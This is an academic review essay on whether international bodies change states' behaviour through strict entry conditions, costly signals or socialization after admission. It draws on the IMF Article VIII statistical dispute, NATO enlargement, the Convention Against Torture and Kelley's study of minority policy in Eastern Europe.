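The dispute over anticipatory compliance also concerns Article VIII. About four years before states accepted it, the share with restrictions fell sharply, from 70 to 31 percent. Simmons and Hopkins credit the treaty with such changes, because a government that will face consequences for breaking its promise has good reason to find out beforehand whether it can keep it.

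Von Stein accepts that this is plausible but gives several reasons to doubt it. One is that the IMF usually waits until states have cut their restrictions before pressing them to make a binding promise. If the prospect of making that promise led states to reform, the IMF should press them earlier.

A second reason is that states were considerably less likely to restrict payments in the year they accepted Article VIII than in the years that followed. A government that had reformed to protect its reputation would be foolish to relapse so soon, since investors would conclude that it had behaved well only to qualify.

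Von Stein also found that states which eventually accepted Article VIII had fewer restrictions than states which never did, even when acceptance was more than four years away. The prospect of a commitment is unlikely to explain such an early difference, so the two groups probably differed from the start. If concern for reputation had caused the early reforms, it should also have restrained states after they joined, but her estimates show little sign of this.

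These objections weaken the case for the reputation mechanism more than the case for leverage. Von Stein attributes the unusually good behaviour in the year of acceptance to an entry condition, since the IMF generally did not let members accept Article VIII while they still had restrictions. The later relapse would follow if states had removed their restrictions to meet this condition and then relaxed. But it would also follow if they had simply waited for a year in which they had no restrictions and then signed, so it cannot show that the condition changed any state.

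The long-standing difference between the two groups is good evidence of selection, but it does not explain the sudden fall in restrictions. Something must have changed about four years before acceptance. Von Stein suggests that a country's leaders may have come to share the IMF's economic views, which led them to lift restrictions and later make the commitment. Simmons and Hopkins would say the leaders lifted restrictions to prepare for the commitment. The restriction figures fit both accounts.

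The fall may also be smaller than it looks. Among states that Simmons and Hopkins could match with a similar state that had not signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70.5 to 65.9 percent over the four years before signature. They present this as a correction to von Stein, but it also leaves less early reform that could be attributed to the treaty.

Von Stein ends by asking when the prospect of joining is enough to make a noncompliant state comply. For Article VIII, that depends heavily on how much investors cared about it, since the IMF itself offered so little in return. Leverage should be easier to detect where membership brings a large benefit that outsiders cannot get, such as WTO market access.

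## The case for costly entry as a signal of intent

A third position is that demanding entry terms may be worth having even if the sceptics are right that every state that joins a body already met its terms and would have kept meeting them anyway. On this view, members can use the terms to judge which states they can trust.

This matters when cooperation leaves a state exposed. Suppose a body's members could share sensitive technical information with newcomers. They gain 6 by sharing with a state that intends to keep the rules and lose 10 by sharing with one that doesn't. If half the applicants are of each kind and nobody can tell them apart, sharing loses 2 on average, so members share nothing. If the entry terms keep out the unreliable half, members can share with every state they admit and gain 6 each time.

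### What makes a cost informative

Any applicant can say that it intends to comply. The standard account of when actions are more convincing than words comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described an employer who cannot tell able workers, worth 2 to the firm, from less able ones, worth 1. Education in this example does not make anyone more productive, but each unit takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in wages for an able worker and 1 for a less able one. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker will put in effort equivalent to 0.75 to earn an extra 1, but a less able worker would have to put in 1.5 and so will not. The employer can then use education to tell the two apart.

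The same reasoning applies to admission. Let membership be worth B to any state. Meeting the terms costs L to a state that is willing to live by the rules and H to one that is not. Joining separates the two when

L ≤ B < H

If B is 10, L is 4 and H is 14, the willing state gains 6 by joining and the unwilling state would lose 4, so only the willing state joins. If B rises to 15, the unwilling state gains 1 by joining, so it joins too. The table adds variations, assuming that stricter terms raise both costs in proportion.

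| Terms | B | L | H | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 14 | Willing only |
| Original, with richer benefits | 15 | 4 | 14 | Both |
| 10 percent stricter, with richer benefits | 15 | 4.4 | 15.4 | Willing only |
| Half as strict | 10 | 2 | 7 | Both |
| Three times as strict | 10 | 12 | 42 | Neither |

Larger benefits therefore weaken the signal, although they strengthen a body's leverage. In the second row, the unwilling state bears a burden of 14 to meet the terms. If it would not have met them otherwise, the body has changed its behaviour, but members can no longer tell which of the two states will relapse after joining. A body that wants both to reform states and to learn their intentions has to make its terms stricter as membership becomes more valuable.

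Making entry conditions stricter than necessary is wasteful. In the first row, the body could relax its terms by a quarter and still keep the unwilling state out. Spence makes the same point about education. Once a requirement separates able workers from less able ones, raising it further improves the sorting "not one bit" and only increases the able workers' costs.

Even a well-chosen requirement can leave everyone worse off. In Spence's example, if half the workers are able and there is no education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the education requirement, able workers end up with 1.25 after subtracting their effort, and the others get 1. So the case for screening depends on what members do with the information. In the invented body, they use it to share secrets they would otherwise have kept. If they would have treated every applicant the same anyway, the willing states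 gain nothing by meeting the requirement.

The requirement must also be harder to meet for the states it is supposed to keep out. A flat entrance fee costs both kinds of state the same, so it cannot separate them if they value membership equally. Spence shows that a requirement can persist even when everyone meets it and it conveys no information, because anyone who failed to meet it would look bad. Terms that a state can easily meet whatever it intends are equally uninformative, such as a promise to test its AI models when it has none. Opening factories to inspectors is a better test, since a state with nothing to hide gives up little by doing so.

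### Costs at entry and costs on breach

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways states can make a signal costly: sinking costs and tying hands. A leader who mobilizes troops sinks costs, because the money is spent whatever happens next. A leader who publicly promises to defend an ally ties hands, because voters may punish a retreat, but the promise costs nothing if the leader keeps it.

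Entry conditions that require work in advance signal intent mostly through sunk costs, while penalties for breach do so by tying a state's hands. The treaty against payment restrictions discussed earlier relied entirely on tied hands, because joining was free.

After entry, a state that has spent 4 on qualifying does not get it back by keeping its promises. Members can learn something about the state from that expense, but it gives the state no new reason to comply. Members can also learn from a state's willingness to accept a penalty for breach, and the penalty does give it a reason to comply. But if circumstances change, the state may have to choose between a painful policy and the penalty. Fearon's models show a similar trade-off in crises, where tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

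In those models leaders never bluff, meaning that they never send a costly signal and then back down when challenged. This result depends on keeping the two kinds of cost apart. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that a state must pay for mobilization regardless, and that mobilization also raises its chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Real entry conditions often combine the two as well, so members should be careful about assuming that every state that met them is sincere.

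Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two kinds of cost that fit admission fairly well. Installment costs fall due over time whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A state pays reducible costs now but can offset them later by doing what it said it would do. A state that builds a laboratory for inspectors before it joins has paid a reducible cost, because the laboratory makes later inspections cheaper but is a waste of money if the state turns the inspectors away.

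Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened to go to war unless another withdrew from disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
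| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more credible only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 did no better than no cost. If this carries over to admission, slightly burdensome terms may not reassure anyone unless they require investments that benefit a state only if it complies.

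That assumption is quite uncertain, because the participants were members of the public judging a threat of war, and an official judging an applicant's promise may reason differently. Comparisons between the rows are also risky. The costless threats should have been equally credible, but their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each experiment must have affected the answers.

### NATO's new members

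NATO's expansion after the Cold War is the best-known application of this logic to admission. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal had conjectured that international bodies will restrict membership more when they are unsure what other states want. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, argues that NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic illustrates this. All three had belonged to the rival Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Candidates had to meet standards on democratization, civilian control of the military, and border and ethnic disputes with their neighbours.

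Such standards might separate candidates because a government that wants quiet borders gives up little by settling a dispute, while one that hopes to regain territory gives up a great deal. The signalling model also implies that the standards can be neither too lax nor too strict. If NATO had asked only for a declaration of peaceful intent, governments with territorial ambitions could have joined too, and members would have learned nothing about applicants' intentions. If it had asked for more than even a peaceful government could accept, peaceful governments would have stayed out and looked unreliable.

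In Kydd's account, NATO's entry standards both sorted candidates and encouraged states that hoped to join to behave more cooperatively. Because of this anticipatory compliance, NATO isn't a clear example of selecting states without changing them.

NATO enlargement also shows that a signal can reassure one audience and alarm another. Kydd argues that enlargement built trust with the new members but damaged it between NATO and Russia. This may be because the two audiences had different worries. The entry criteria tested how candidates treated their neighbours. That might have given Russia some reassurance, since a new member that has settled its disputes is less likely to draw its allies into a war, but Russia also had to judge what a larger alliance might do to a state outside it.

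### When the cost measures something else

A state may find the entry terms easy to meet for reasons other than good intentions. Spence notes that the cost of a signal can vary with one kind of ability and not another. For states, the obvious candidate is wealth. Suppose that membership is still worth 10. A poor state that is willing to comply has to hire and train inspectors from scratch, which costs it 12. A rich state that would rather not comply already has inspectors and can meet the terms for 8. The rich state joins and the poor one stays out, so members who read admission as a sign of good faith trust a state that would rather not comply.

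The body could pay for the training. A grant of 4 would cut the poor state's cost to 8, and it would join. But the rich state would still be a member, and a grant to all applicants would lower its cost too. To keep it out, the body needs terms that money does not make easier to meet, such as giving inspectors access to places that a government with something to hide would want closed.

Mistakes of this kind can last a long time. Spence's employer revises its beliefs by watching the people it hires, but learns nothing about those who never apply. Similarly, if members of a body believe that states which cannot meet the terms are unreliable, and never admit any, they will never find out that some of those states would have made good members.

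A state's intentions can also change when its government does. A government that carries out a difficult reform to join gives other members evidence of its own intentions, but the next government may have quite different aims. Because the successor didn't choose to make the reform, members can infer little from its membership about whether it intends to comply, although a penalty for breach still gives it a reason to.

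Installment costs help to some extent. If members must pay for inspections every year, each government has to decide whether to keep paying. But withdrawing usually attracts more attention than never joining, so even a reluctant government may keep paying to avoid a row. Other members therefore learn something about a government's intent from each payment, but less than they learned from its original decision to join.

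### When joining advertises defiance

One strange objection is that a state might join a treaty to show that it will break it. Hollyer and Rosendorff make this argument about the 1984 United Nations convention in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture* (2011). They start from an earlier, puzzling statistical finding that, among authoritarian states, those that tortured more were more likely to sign.

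The convention requires its parties to make torture a crime and to extradite or try suspects found on their territory. These duties hardly threaten a ruler in office, because domestic courts are unlikely to indict a sitting dictator and foreign governments are unlikely to arrest one. But they seriously threaten a ruler who has lost power and wants to live abroad. In 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that Augusto Pinochet could face extradition to Spain for torture committed after Britain ratified the convention in 1988, even though he had negotiated an amnesty at home.

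A ruler who signs therefore accepts a penalty that applies only if they lose power. Hollyer and Rosendorff assume that rulers differ in how much they value office, and that the opposition cannot tell how much a given ruler values it. Those who value it most will repress hardest to keep it, so they risk less by signing because they are less likely to fall and incur the penalty. When the opposition sees a ruler sign, it concludes that resistance will probably fail and puts less effort into it.

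The same condition as before applies here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the penalty is 10 and a quieter opposition is worth 3 to any ruler. A ruthless ruler with a 10 percent chance of losing power expects to lose 1 by signing, and a weaker one with a 50 percent chance expects to lose 5, so only the ruthless ruler signs. The convention separates the two, but it selects the one less likely to comply. As with entry terms, the penalty separates rulers only if it falls within a range. In the model, all rulers sign if it is very low and none do if it is very high.

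The full model also covers what happens after a state decides whether to sign. In states that sign, a quieter opposition gives the ruler less reason to torture, but the threat of prosecution gives the ruler more reason to hold on to power by any means. Which effect is larger depends on the model's assumptions. In states that do not sign, the opposition infers that the ruler is weak and resists more, and the ruler responds with more repression.

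Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the argument on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996. Regimes that later signed were about 15 percentage points more likely to be in the worst category of one torture index, a difference on the border of statistical significance. At any given time, signatories' estimated risk of losing power was about half that of similar non-signatories. Hollyer and Rosendorff also report suggestive evidence that opposition and torture both declined after signing.

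The legal scholar Oona Hathaway offered a rival explanation. She argued that dictators lose nothing by signing the Convention Against Torture, because they face no independent courts or opposition parties that could enforce it. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that all dictatorships should then have signed, but 74 of the 129 never did.

Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, offers a more serious alternative. Where a dictatorship allows several parties, more people challenge it and some go further than the regime will tolerate, so there is more torture. The same parties press the government for concessions, and signing the convention is a fairly small one. On this account, torture and signing go together because both result from shared power, not because governments sign to signal ruthlessness.

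Hollyer and Rosendorff ask why an opposition would press for a treaty that does not restrain the government. The question is reasonable, but people do campaign for promises that may turn out to be empty, especially if they hope to use them later. Hollyer and Rosendorff's statistical reply is stronger. Controlling for opposition parties makes the link between torture and signing insignificant only when Vreeland also includes many other variables. Even then, the measures of torture and of opposition parties overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. The survival result also controls for whether a regime allowed several parties.

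Rulers may instead sign as part of a bargain, offering less repression in return for less resistance. Hollyer and Rosendorff doubt this because the opposition has no similar way to commit to its side, and because rulers who expect to stay in power have little to fear from penalties that start only after they leave it.

None of these replies removes a weakness in the survival evidence. Rulers who feel secure for any reason, such as a loyal army, have little fear of prosecution after they leave office. They may sign to win foreign approval and then stay in power because of the army, even if the opposition learned nothing from the signature. Hollyer and Rosendorff acknowledge that their survival tests cannot separate this selection from the effect of the signal. The decline in opposition is more relevant evidence, but it is only suggestive.

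Their focus on signing is also a problem. They chose it because signing is the executive's own decision and comes before ratification. But the duties that make the convention dangerous to a fallen ruler bind a state only once it has ratified or acceded, so taking that step should show resolve more convincingly. When they measured ratification instead, the effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

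If the argument is right, it is a reason to be wary of penalties that come late and reach only some violators, and less so of terms that a state must meet before it joins. A ruler can sign the convention while the torture continues because nobody checks the prisons first. If inspectors had to confirm that torture had stopped before a state was admitted, a ruler could no longer get in by displaying a willingness to torture.

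## The case for admitting states first and changing them inside

The usual complaint against strict entry conditions is that they tend to exclude the states whose conduct most needs to change, and those states then have little contact with the people who might change it. If the torture convention had required prison inspections before a state could join, for example, it would have shut out many of the governments that torture most. Supporters of easier entry would admit such states and rely on socialization, in which existing members argue with the newcomers, praise and criticize them, and draw them into shared routines.

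A body that admits states first and tries to change them afterwards gives up its leverage over applicants. If a body with easy entry, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, wants to change its members' conduct, it has to use socialization to bring about the changes that entry conditions might have produced.

### Persuasion, status and routine

Suppose a state that dislikes factory inspections joins a body whose members accept them. Its delegates might find the arguments convincing and go home in favour of inspections, which Johnston, in *Social States*, calls persuasion. They might stay unconvinced but recommend inspections anyway, because they are tired of criticism at every meeting and their government wants a reputation as a responsible power. Johnston calls this social influence. Or they might copy other delegations because they are new and don't yet know how the body works, which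 he calls mimicking.

Checkel (2005) gives a similar list in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, which introduces a collection of European studies. "Normative suasion" is much like Johnston's persuasion. "Role playing" is closer to mimicking: officials learn what people in their position do and then do it without much thought. "Strategic calculation" means responding to rewards and penalties, including social ones such as praise and shame.

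Why an official supports inspections matters most when the pressure stops. An official who was persuaded still has a reason to support them when nobody is watching, unlike one who only wanted approval. Support that comes from routine may last until someone has a reason to question it.

Persuasion takes time and repeated contact, while social influence takes publicity and a group whose good opinion the state values. Low-bar entry could weaken social influence, since a body that admits everyone confers little status.

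Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, argue that one way states change is through acculturation, which means conforming to the group around them. They say that taking this process seriously leads to recommendations for human rights bodies that "defy conventional wisdom". If governments do conform in this way, a body that keeps offenders out also separates them from the states whose influence is most likely to improve them.

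### What membership does to officials

Johnston tested these ideas on China's participation in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. China was a good subject because it was a relative novice in such institutions, as Olson (2012) notes in a review of *Social States*. Johnston looked for cooperation that did not serve China's material power. In 1996, for example, China signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, although its arsenal was far smaller than those of the United States and Russia and it had more to gain from further testing than they did. Johnston attributes the decision largely to concern for China's image.

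His main evidence of persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that Southeast Asian states set up in 1994. Chinese officials were wary of it at first, but some of those who worked on it came to favour discussing security in a multilateral setting. The Forum asked for little policy change in advance, so it is close to the low-bar entry that supporters have in mind. But China is only one case, and it was opening up in many other ways at the time. The officials who worked on the Forum may also have been more open to its ideas than their colleagues from the start.

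Hooghe (2005) looked for socialization in the European Commission, where it should be easiest to find (*Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*). The Commission drafts the laws of the European Union (EU), has a legal duty to put the union's interest ahead of any single country's, and recruits and promotes its own staff. Hooghe surveyed its most senior permanent officials in 1996 and 2002 and received 198 replies. In the 2002 survey, their average support for making decisions at European level across thirteen policy areas was 65 percent, compared with 56 percent among national elites and 53 percent among the public in other surveys.

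Officials might have become pro-European at work, or they might have applied because they already were. Hooghe therefore scored their support for supranational government from 1 to 7 and compared officials with shorter and longer service. Each extra year of service was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points. At that rate, a neutral recruit would need seventy-one years to become a mild supporter, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Officials' backgrounds mattered more. Those from federal countries, who had grown up with several levels of government, were noticeably more supportive of adding another.

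Among the 78 officials who had joined before they turned thirty, however, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, or a full point in about thirteen years. Most other bodies could not count on this effect, because they rarely recruit people so young. A typical member state's delegates are experienced officials who attend meetings for a few weeks a year and depend on their own government for promotion.

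Selection does not seem to explain everything either. Only about a quarter of the officials Hooghe interviewed gave European ideals as a reason for joining, while 39 percent mentioned their careers.

The results are somewhat better where contact is more intense. In *The Janus Face of Brussels*, Lewis studied the committee of national ambassadors that prepares meetings of EU ministers. He found evidence of role playing and persuasion as well as calculation, and stressed the committee's heavy workload and insulation from domestic politics. An agency that holds one large public conference a year would lack both that workload and that insulation.

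Both studies belong to Checkel's collection. In its closing article, *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges*, Zürn and Checkel (2005) observe that there were good reasons to expect a lot of socialization in Europe. The cases showed, however, that its effects were often weak and secondary to national politics.

### Do members grow more alike?

Small changes among officials might still add up over decades. Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, found that pairs of states that shared memberships in intergovernmental organizations came to have more similar interests over time, both worldwide and within regions. Taninchev (2015), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence*, argues that organizations that bring officials together more often should produce more convergence,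 because the officials have more chances to persuade one another.

Something similar seems to happen with human rights. In a 2010 study of 137 countries between 1982 and 2000, summarized by The Journalist's Resource, Brian Greenhill asked whether respect for human rights also spreads through organizations unrelated to them. Greenhill (2012), in *Norm Transmission in International Organizations*, reports strong convergence among members even without the organizations most directly concerned with human rights. This makes coercion a less likely explanation, since trade and fisheries bodies seldom punish their members for torture.

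The difficulty is that like-minded states join the same bodies. *Democratization and International Organizations* found that, between 1965 and 2000, states moving towards democracy tended to join organizations made up of democracies. Such a state will grow more like its fellow members even if the organization does nothing, because it was already becoming more democratic. The study also found that democratizing states were less likely to slide back if they joined a relatively democratic organization, but it attributes this mainly to the commitment their leaders had made, not to a change in anyone's views.

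Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?*, tried to get around part of the problem by tracking countries before and after they joined the EU. Researchers usually infer what states want from their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. But EU members coordinate those votes every morning while the assembly is in session, so similar votes may show only what Johnston called "public conformity without private acceptance". Chelotti and colleagues instead used the speech each government gives at the start of the assembly's annual session. Governments write these speeches without consulting one another, and one German official called them "the most sovereign thing that a country does" at the United Nations.

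The study covered 162 countries from 1971 to 2014. Software compared the words in the speeches and placed each speech on a scale with the EU's own speech at one end and Russia's at the other. A second scale used the United States in place of Russia. If countries aligned with the EU only to get in, they should have moved toward it most while applying and drifted back after joining.

Chelotti and colleagues found the opposite. On the scale between the EU and Russia, membership was associated with a shift of 0.216 towards the EU, compared with 0.130 for having applied and 0.104 for being an official candidate. Members did not move back in later years.

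This is probably the best statistical evidence for socialization, but the figures' margins of error overlap, so their order is less certain than it looks. Speeches also commit a government to very little. And the EU's entry conditions are among the strictest of any international body. Its new members had spent years rewriting their laws to qualify, so their later convergence cannot show how a state admitted without that preparation would have behaved.

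### When persuasion alone worked, and when it did not

Eastern Europe in the 1990s offers a more direct comparison, because some organizations active there could still withhold membership and others could not. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, studied how three of them tried to change policy towards ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania. All four countries already belonged to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body, so it could only advise, persuade and criticize. The EU and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, could do the same and also make reform a condition of joining.

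The disputes were serious. About 700,000 Russian speakers became stateless when Latvia regained its independence. In Slovakia and Romania, nationalist parties campaigned against the Hungarian minority.

Kelley interviewed 76 people and divided the decade's disputes into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. She then judged whether the resulting law was compatible with international standards and with what the organizations had asked for.

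| What the organizations did | Compatible | Partly compatible | Not compatible | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Persuasion and criticism only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Membership conditions as well | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

Persuasion and criticism alone did little better than nothing. With membership conditions, the share of fully compatible laws rose from 8 to 74 percent.

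The gap was also large where domestic opposition to reform was strong. Governments passed fully compatible laws in seven of twelve such cases with conditions and in none of fifteen without them, although three of the fifteen produced partly compatible laws. Kelley concludes that persuasion works mainly where opposition is low. That is plausible, but her statistical model's estimate that persuasion has a 74 percent chance of success there has little support, because her data contain only one case in which the organizations relied on persuasion alone and opposition was weak.

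Romania shows what can happen when a body admits a state on a promise. In 1993 the Council of Europe invited Romania to join and proposed that it pass a law on national minorities as soon as possible. Romania joined but made little progress on the law. Council representatives returned in 1994 and complained that the government had only partly kept its word, and the OSCE pressed it too. In January 1995 the government formalized a coalition with three nationalist parties, which ended the law's chances of passing. Some of its provisions became part of other legislation after the president left office.

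The Council was tougher with Latvia. In June 1994 the Latvian parliament passed a citizenship law with annual quotas so low that many residents would have died before they could become citizens. The Council had warned that it would not admit Latvia on those terms. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back, and by late July parliament had replaced the quotas. The Council then recommended Latvia for membership. For the next several years, European organizations tried and failed to persuade Latvia to fix the remaining problems. Latvia conceded in 1998, after the EU had made resolving the core issues a condition of EU membership.

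Estonia behaved similarly. Since 1992, the OSCE had been asking it to let stateless children become citizens. The EU made the same demand in July 1997, and Estonia's parliament agreed in December 1998.

Conditions failed too, especially in Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar. He resisted bilingual school certificates and insisted on changing the election law, even though this put EU membership at risk. On elections, at least, he personally benefited from defying the organizations.

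### The choice of where to set conditions

The organizations chose which disputes to enter and where to set conditions, which complicates the comparison. Kelley notes that they were more likely to get involved where opposition was strong. If anything, taking on these harder cases makes their overall effect look smaller than it was.

But her point does not help much in comparing conditions with persuasion. Opposition was strong in about 60 percent of the cases in both groups. It was weak in five of the nineteen cases with conditions and one of the twenty-five without, so the group with conditions had more easy cases. Comparing only the cases with strong opposition is therefore more reliable, and conditions still did far better in those.

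The organizations may also have set conditions when they sensed that a government was about to give in, which a score for domestic opposition might miss. The EU drew up detailed demands for each country only from 1996, and by then years of persuasion could have made governments more willing to comply. Kelley replies that governments often ignored the same advice for years and then acted shortly before an EU meeting or report. In Slovakia, parliament twice passed a harsh penal code aimed at critics of the state. It defeated the code in February 1997, only a few months after the second vote, when several government supporters switched sides. There had been little persuasion in between. Earlier persuasion may have helped in some of these cases, but it seems unlikely that it would have been enough.

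The organizations never tried conditions without persuasion, so it is equally hard to know how conditions would have worked on their own. Conditions seem to have given governments a reason to act, while the OSCE and the Council of Europe helped them work out what to do. For instance, European advisers helped design the system that replaced Latvia's quotas.

Kelley measured laws, not beliefs, so she would have missed politicians who changed their minds but were outvoted. Such persuasion is of little use to a body that wants to change conduct. Her evidence is weaker on whether the new laws would have survived without outside pressure. None of the four countries reversed them during the study, but all four still hoped to join the EU.

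EU membership was also an unusually large benefit, and few other bodies have as much leverage. Kelley's results give those bodies little reason to expect persuasion to work better.

### When newcomers change the body

If contact changes states, it can change the old members as well as the new ones. Suppose ten members each open 80 percent of their factories to inspectors, and they admit five states of the same size that each open 20 percent. The average falls from 80 to 60. If every state then moves halfway towards the new average, the newcomers rise to 40 and the old members fall to 70. The five newcomers have gained 20 points each and the ten old members have lost 10 each, so the total number of open factories has not changed.

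In this example, admitting states under loose conditions does good overall only if the newcomers' total gains exceed the old members' total losses. A finding that members have grown more alike does not establish this, because the newcomers may have improved or the old members may have declined.

Newcomers can also weaken the rules by voting. If a simple majority of the fifteen can change the inspection rule, the five newcomers need only three old members to vote with them. If changes require unanimity, a single newcomer can block stricter rules. A body could reduce this risk by admitting states in stages and giving them a vote only at the end.

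The EU worried about dilution before it admitted ten countries in 2004, most of them formerly communist. In 1995 the Central and Eastern European applicants backed its foreign policy declarations only about a quarter of the times it invited them to. In 2003 they sided with the United States against France and Germany over Iraq, which the French president, Jacques Chirac, called "childish" and "dangerous". Yet Chelotti and colleagues found that after accession the new members' speeches gave increasing attention to the values and themes of EU foreign policy.

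This counts against the idea that newcomers always dilute a body. It is weaker evidence for admitting states on easy terms, because the ten newcomers had already met demanding conditions and joined fifteen established members. A new agency that admits most of its members at once has no established majority to absorb them.

### Measuring views before and after entry

Better data could settle much of the dispute about socialization. Hooghe suggests comparing people who joined the Commission with potential candidates who chose not to apply, and successful applicants with rejected ones. For an agency made up of states, researchers could interview the officials responsible for the agency's subject before their country joins, a few years later, and after they have moved to other jobs. They would also need to ask the same questions of officials in similar states that stayed out, and of colleagues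 at home who never attend the agency's meetings.

If members' officials were more favourable than outsiders' from the beginning, and the gap stayed the same, selection would explain it. If the gap opened after entry, mainly among those who attended, socialization would be the more likely cause. Hooghe also proposes distinguishing conviction from self-interest by checking whether people's views shift whenever their material incentives do. Interviews would therefore be most informative after a state has stopped receiving benefits that depend on its cooperation.

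Researchers would have to check the answers against what governments then did. Some of Kelley's interviewees recalled politicians who were very polite to the OSCE's envoy in meetings and mocked his suggestions as soon as he left.

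## Can statistics separate selection from effect? The IMF Article VIII dispute

Researchers can study whether joining makes states behave better more easily with Article VIII than with most commitments. The promise is fairly concrete. If an importer owes money to a foreign supplier, for instance, the authorities must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. The IMF also publishes yearly data on which governments restrict payments, and the data cover states that never made the promise.

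Governments mostly restrict payments when foreign currency is running short, or when they want to favour exports over imports. New IMF members can keep their existing restrictions under Article XIV, a transitional arrangement with no time limit. Researchers usually call acceptance of Article VIII "signing". Because the IMF usually urged members to sign only after they had cut their restrictions, signers would tend to have fewer restrictions than other members even if signing had no effect.

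Both sides of the dispute use data that Simmons assembled on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. By von Stein's count, signers had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 percent, and non-signers in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 percent. The two sides disagree about how much of this 50-point gap would have existed without the Article VIII commitment.

Some governments restricted payments after signing. The Dominican Republic did so in all 31 years, Britain from 1967 to 1971, and Singapore only in 1997. Simmons counted every restriction as a breach without checking whether the IMF had temporarily approved it, so some of these governments may have stayed within the rules.

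### Comparing states in similar economic conditions

Signers might restrict less simply because their economies are stronger. Simmons therefore used a logit model, which estimates how several factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Her factors included growth, reserves, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, borrowing from the IMF, and the time since the state last had restrictions. For two states alike in all of these, the estimated probability of restrictions was 87 percent without the promise and 69 percent with it.

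The larger figure of 27 points, which both later papers quote, is the peak effect, for states two years after their last restriction. By five years, the probability of a new restriction was 5.8 percent without the promise and 3.5 percent with it, so there were few restrictions left to prevent.

Simmons knew that states did not sign at random. States that depended more on trade signed sooner, and so did those with neighbours that had signed. When the share of signers in a region was ten percentage points higher, the rate of signing was 31 percent higher. But she did not model the decision to sign when she estimated the effect of signing. She explained in a footnote that she saw no obvious way to do so with these data, and that a reviewer thought the economic factors in her model would very likely deal with the problem.

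Statistics can separate selection from effect only if nothing outside the model made states both sign and keep payments open. Von Stein doubted this, because she found that states that would sign within four years were already 18 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than other non-signers in similar economic conditions. Their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had signed. Something the economic variables missed was changing these states before they signed.

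### Von Stein's selection model

A selection model tries to correct for causes that nobody has measured. Suppose two states look equally unlikely to sign, given their trade, income and reserves, but one signs anyway. Something unmeasured probably led it to sign. If such unexpected signers also restrict payments less than their economic conditions would predict, the same unmeasured cause may explain both the signing and the lighter restrictions.

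Von Stein used three equations. One predicts whether a state signs, and the other two predict restrictions among signers and non-signers separately. The model then estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of signing and restricting. A negative correlation means that unmeasured causes of signing also make restrictions less likely, so a simpler model will attribute their effect to the treaty.

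The correlation was −0.533 for signers and −0.339 for non-signers, though the figure for non-signers was not statistically significant. Von Stein suggests that this difference comes from how the IMF admits states. A government that wants to keep its restrictions rarely gets far enough for the IMF to invite it to sign, so few unwilling states become signers. But the IMF cannot make a willing government sign, so the non-signers include some states that would have complied.

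Von Stein estimated the treaty's effect by calculating an average non-signer's probability of restricting payments twice, once with the equation for non-signers and once with the equation for signers. In a state's first year without restrictions, signing lowered the probability by 13 percentage points. By the second year the effect had almost vanished, although a model that did not correct for selection put it at 23 points. She attributed between 31 and 95 percent of the uncorrected estimate to selection bias, depending on the time since the last restriction.

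The method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the unmeasured causes follow a particular bell-shaped pattern, which nobody can check without measuring them. The second is that some variable affects whether a state signs, and affects its restrictions only through signing. If the IMF had held a lottery for invitations to sign, winning it would have been such a variable. Simmons and Hopkins point out that several variables appear only in von Stein's signing equation, but that she gives no reason to think any of them meets this requirement. Without such a variable, the results depend heavily on the assumed bell shape.

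### A fault in the estimator

Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault. A state can sign only once, so von Stein wanted the signing equation to use only the years up to and including signature. She added a variable equal to one in every later year and zero otherwise, which meant that every observation with a one belonged to a state that had signed. Statistical software estimates each variable's weight by finding the value that best fits the data. Here a larger weight always fits slightly better, so there is no best value, but the software still stops at some point and returns a number. Simmons and Hopkins found 1,232 observations with an estimated probability of signing above 0.999999, and argue that this fault alone is reason to reject her estimates.

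That may be too harsh. An enormous weight on this variable more or less removes the later years from the signing equation, as von Stein intended. But it also removes most of the evidence for her main result, because the correlation of −0.533 depends on surprising signatures, and a signature that the model predicts with certainty is not surprising. If 1,232 of the 1,288 observations in her equation for signers were near certainties, the correlation rests on roughly 56, presumably from the years in which states signed.

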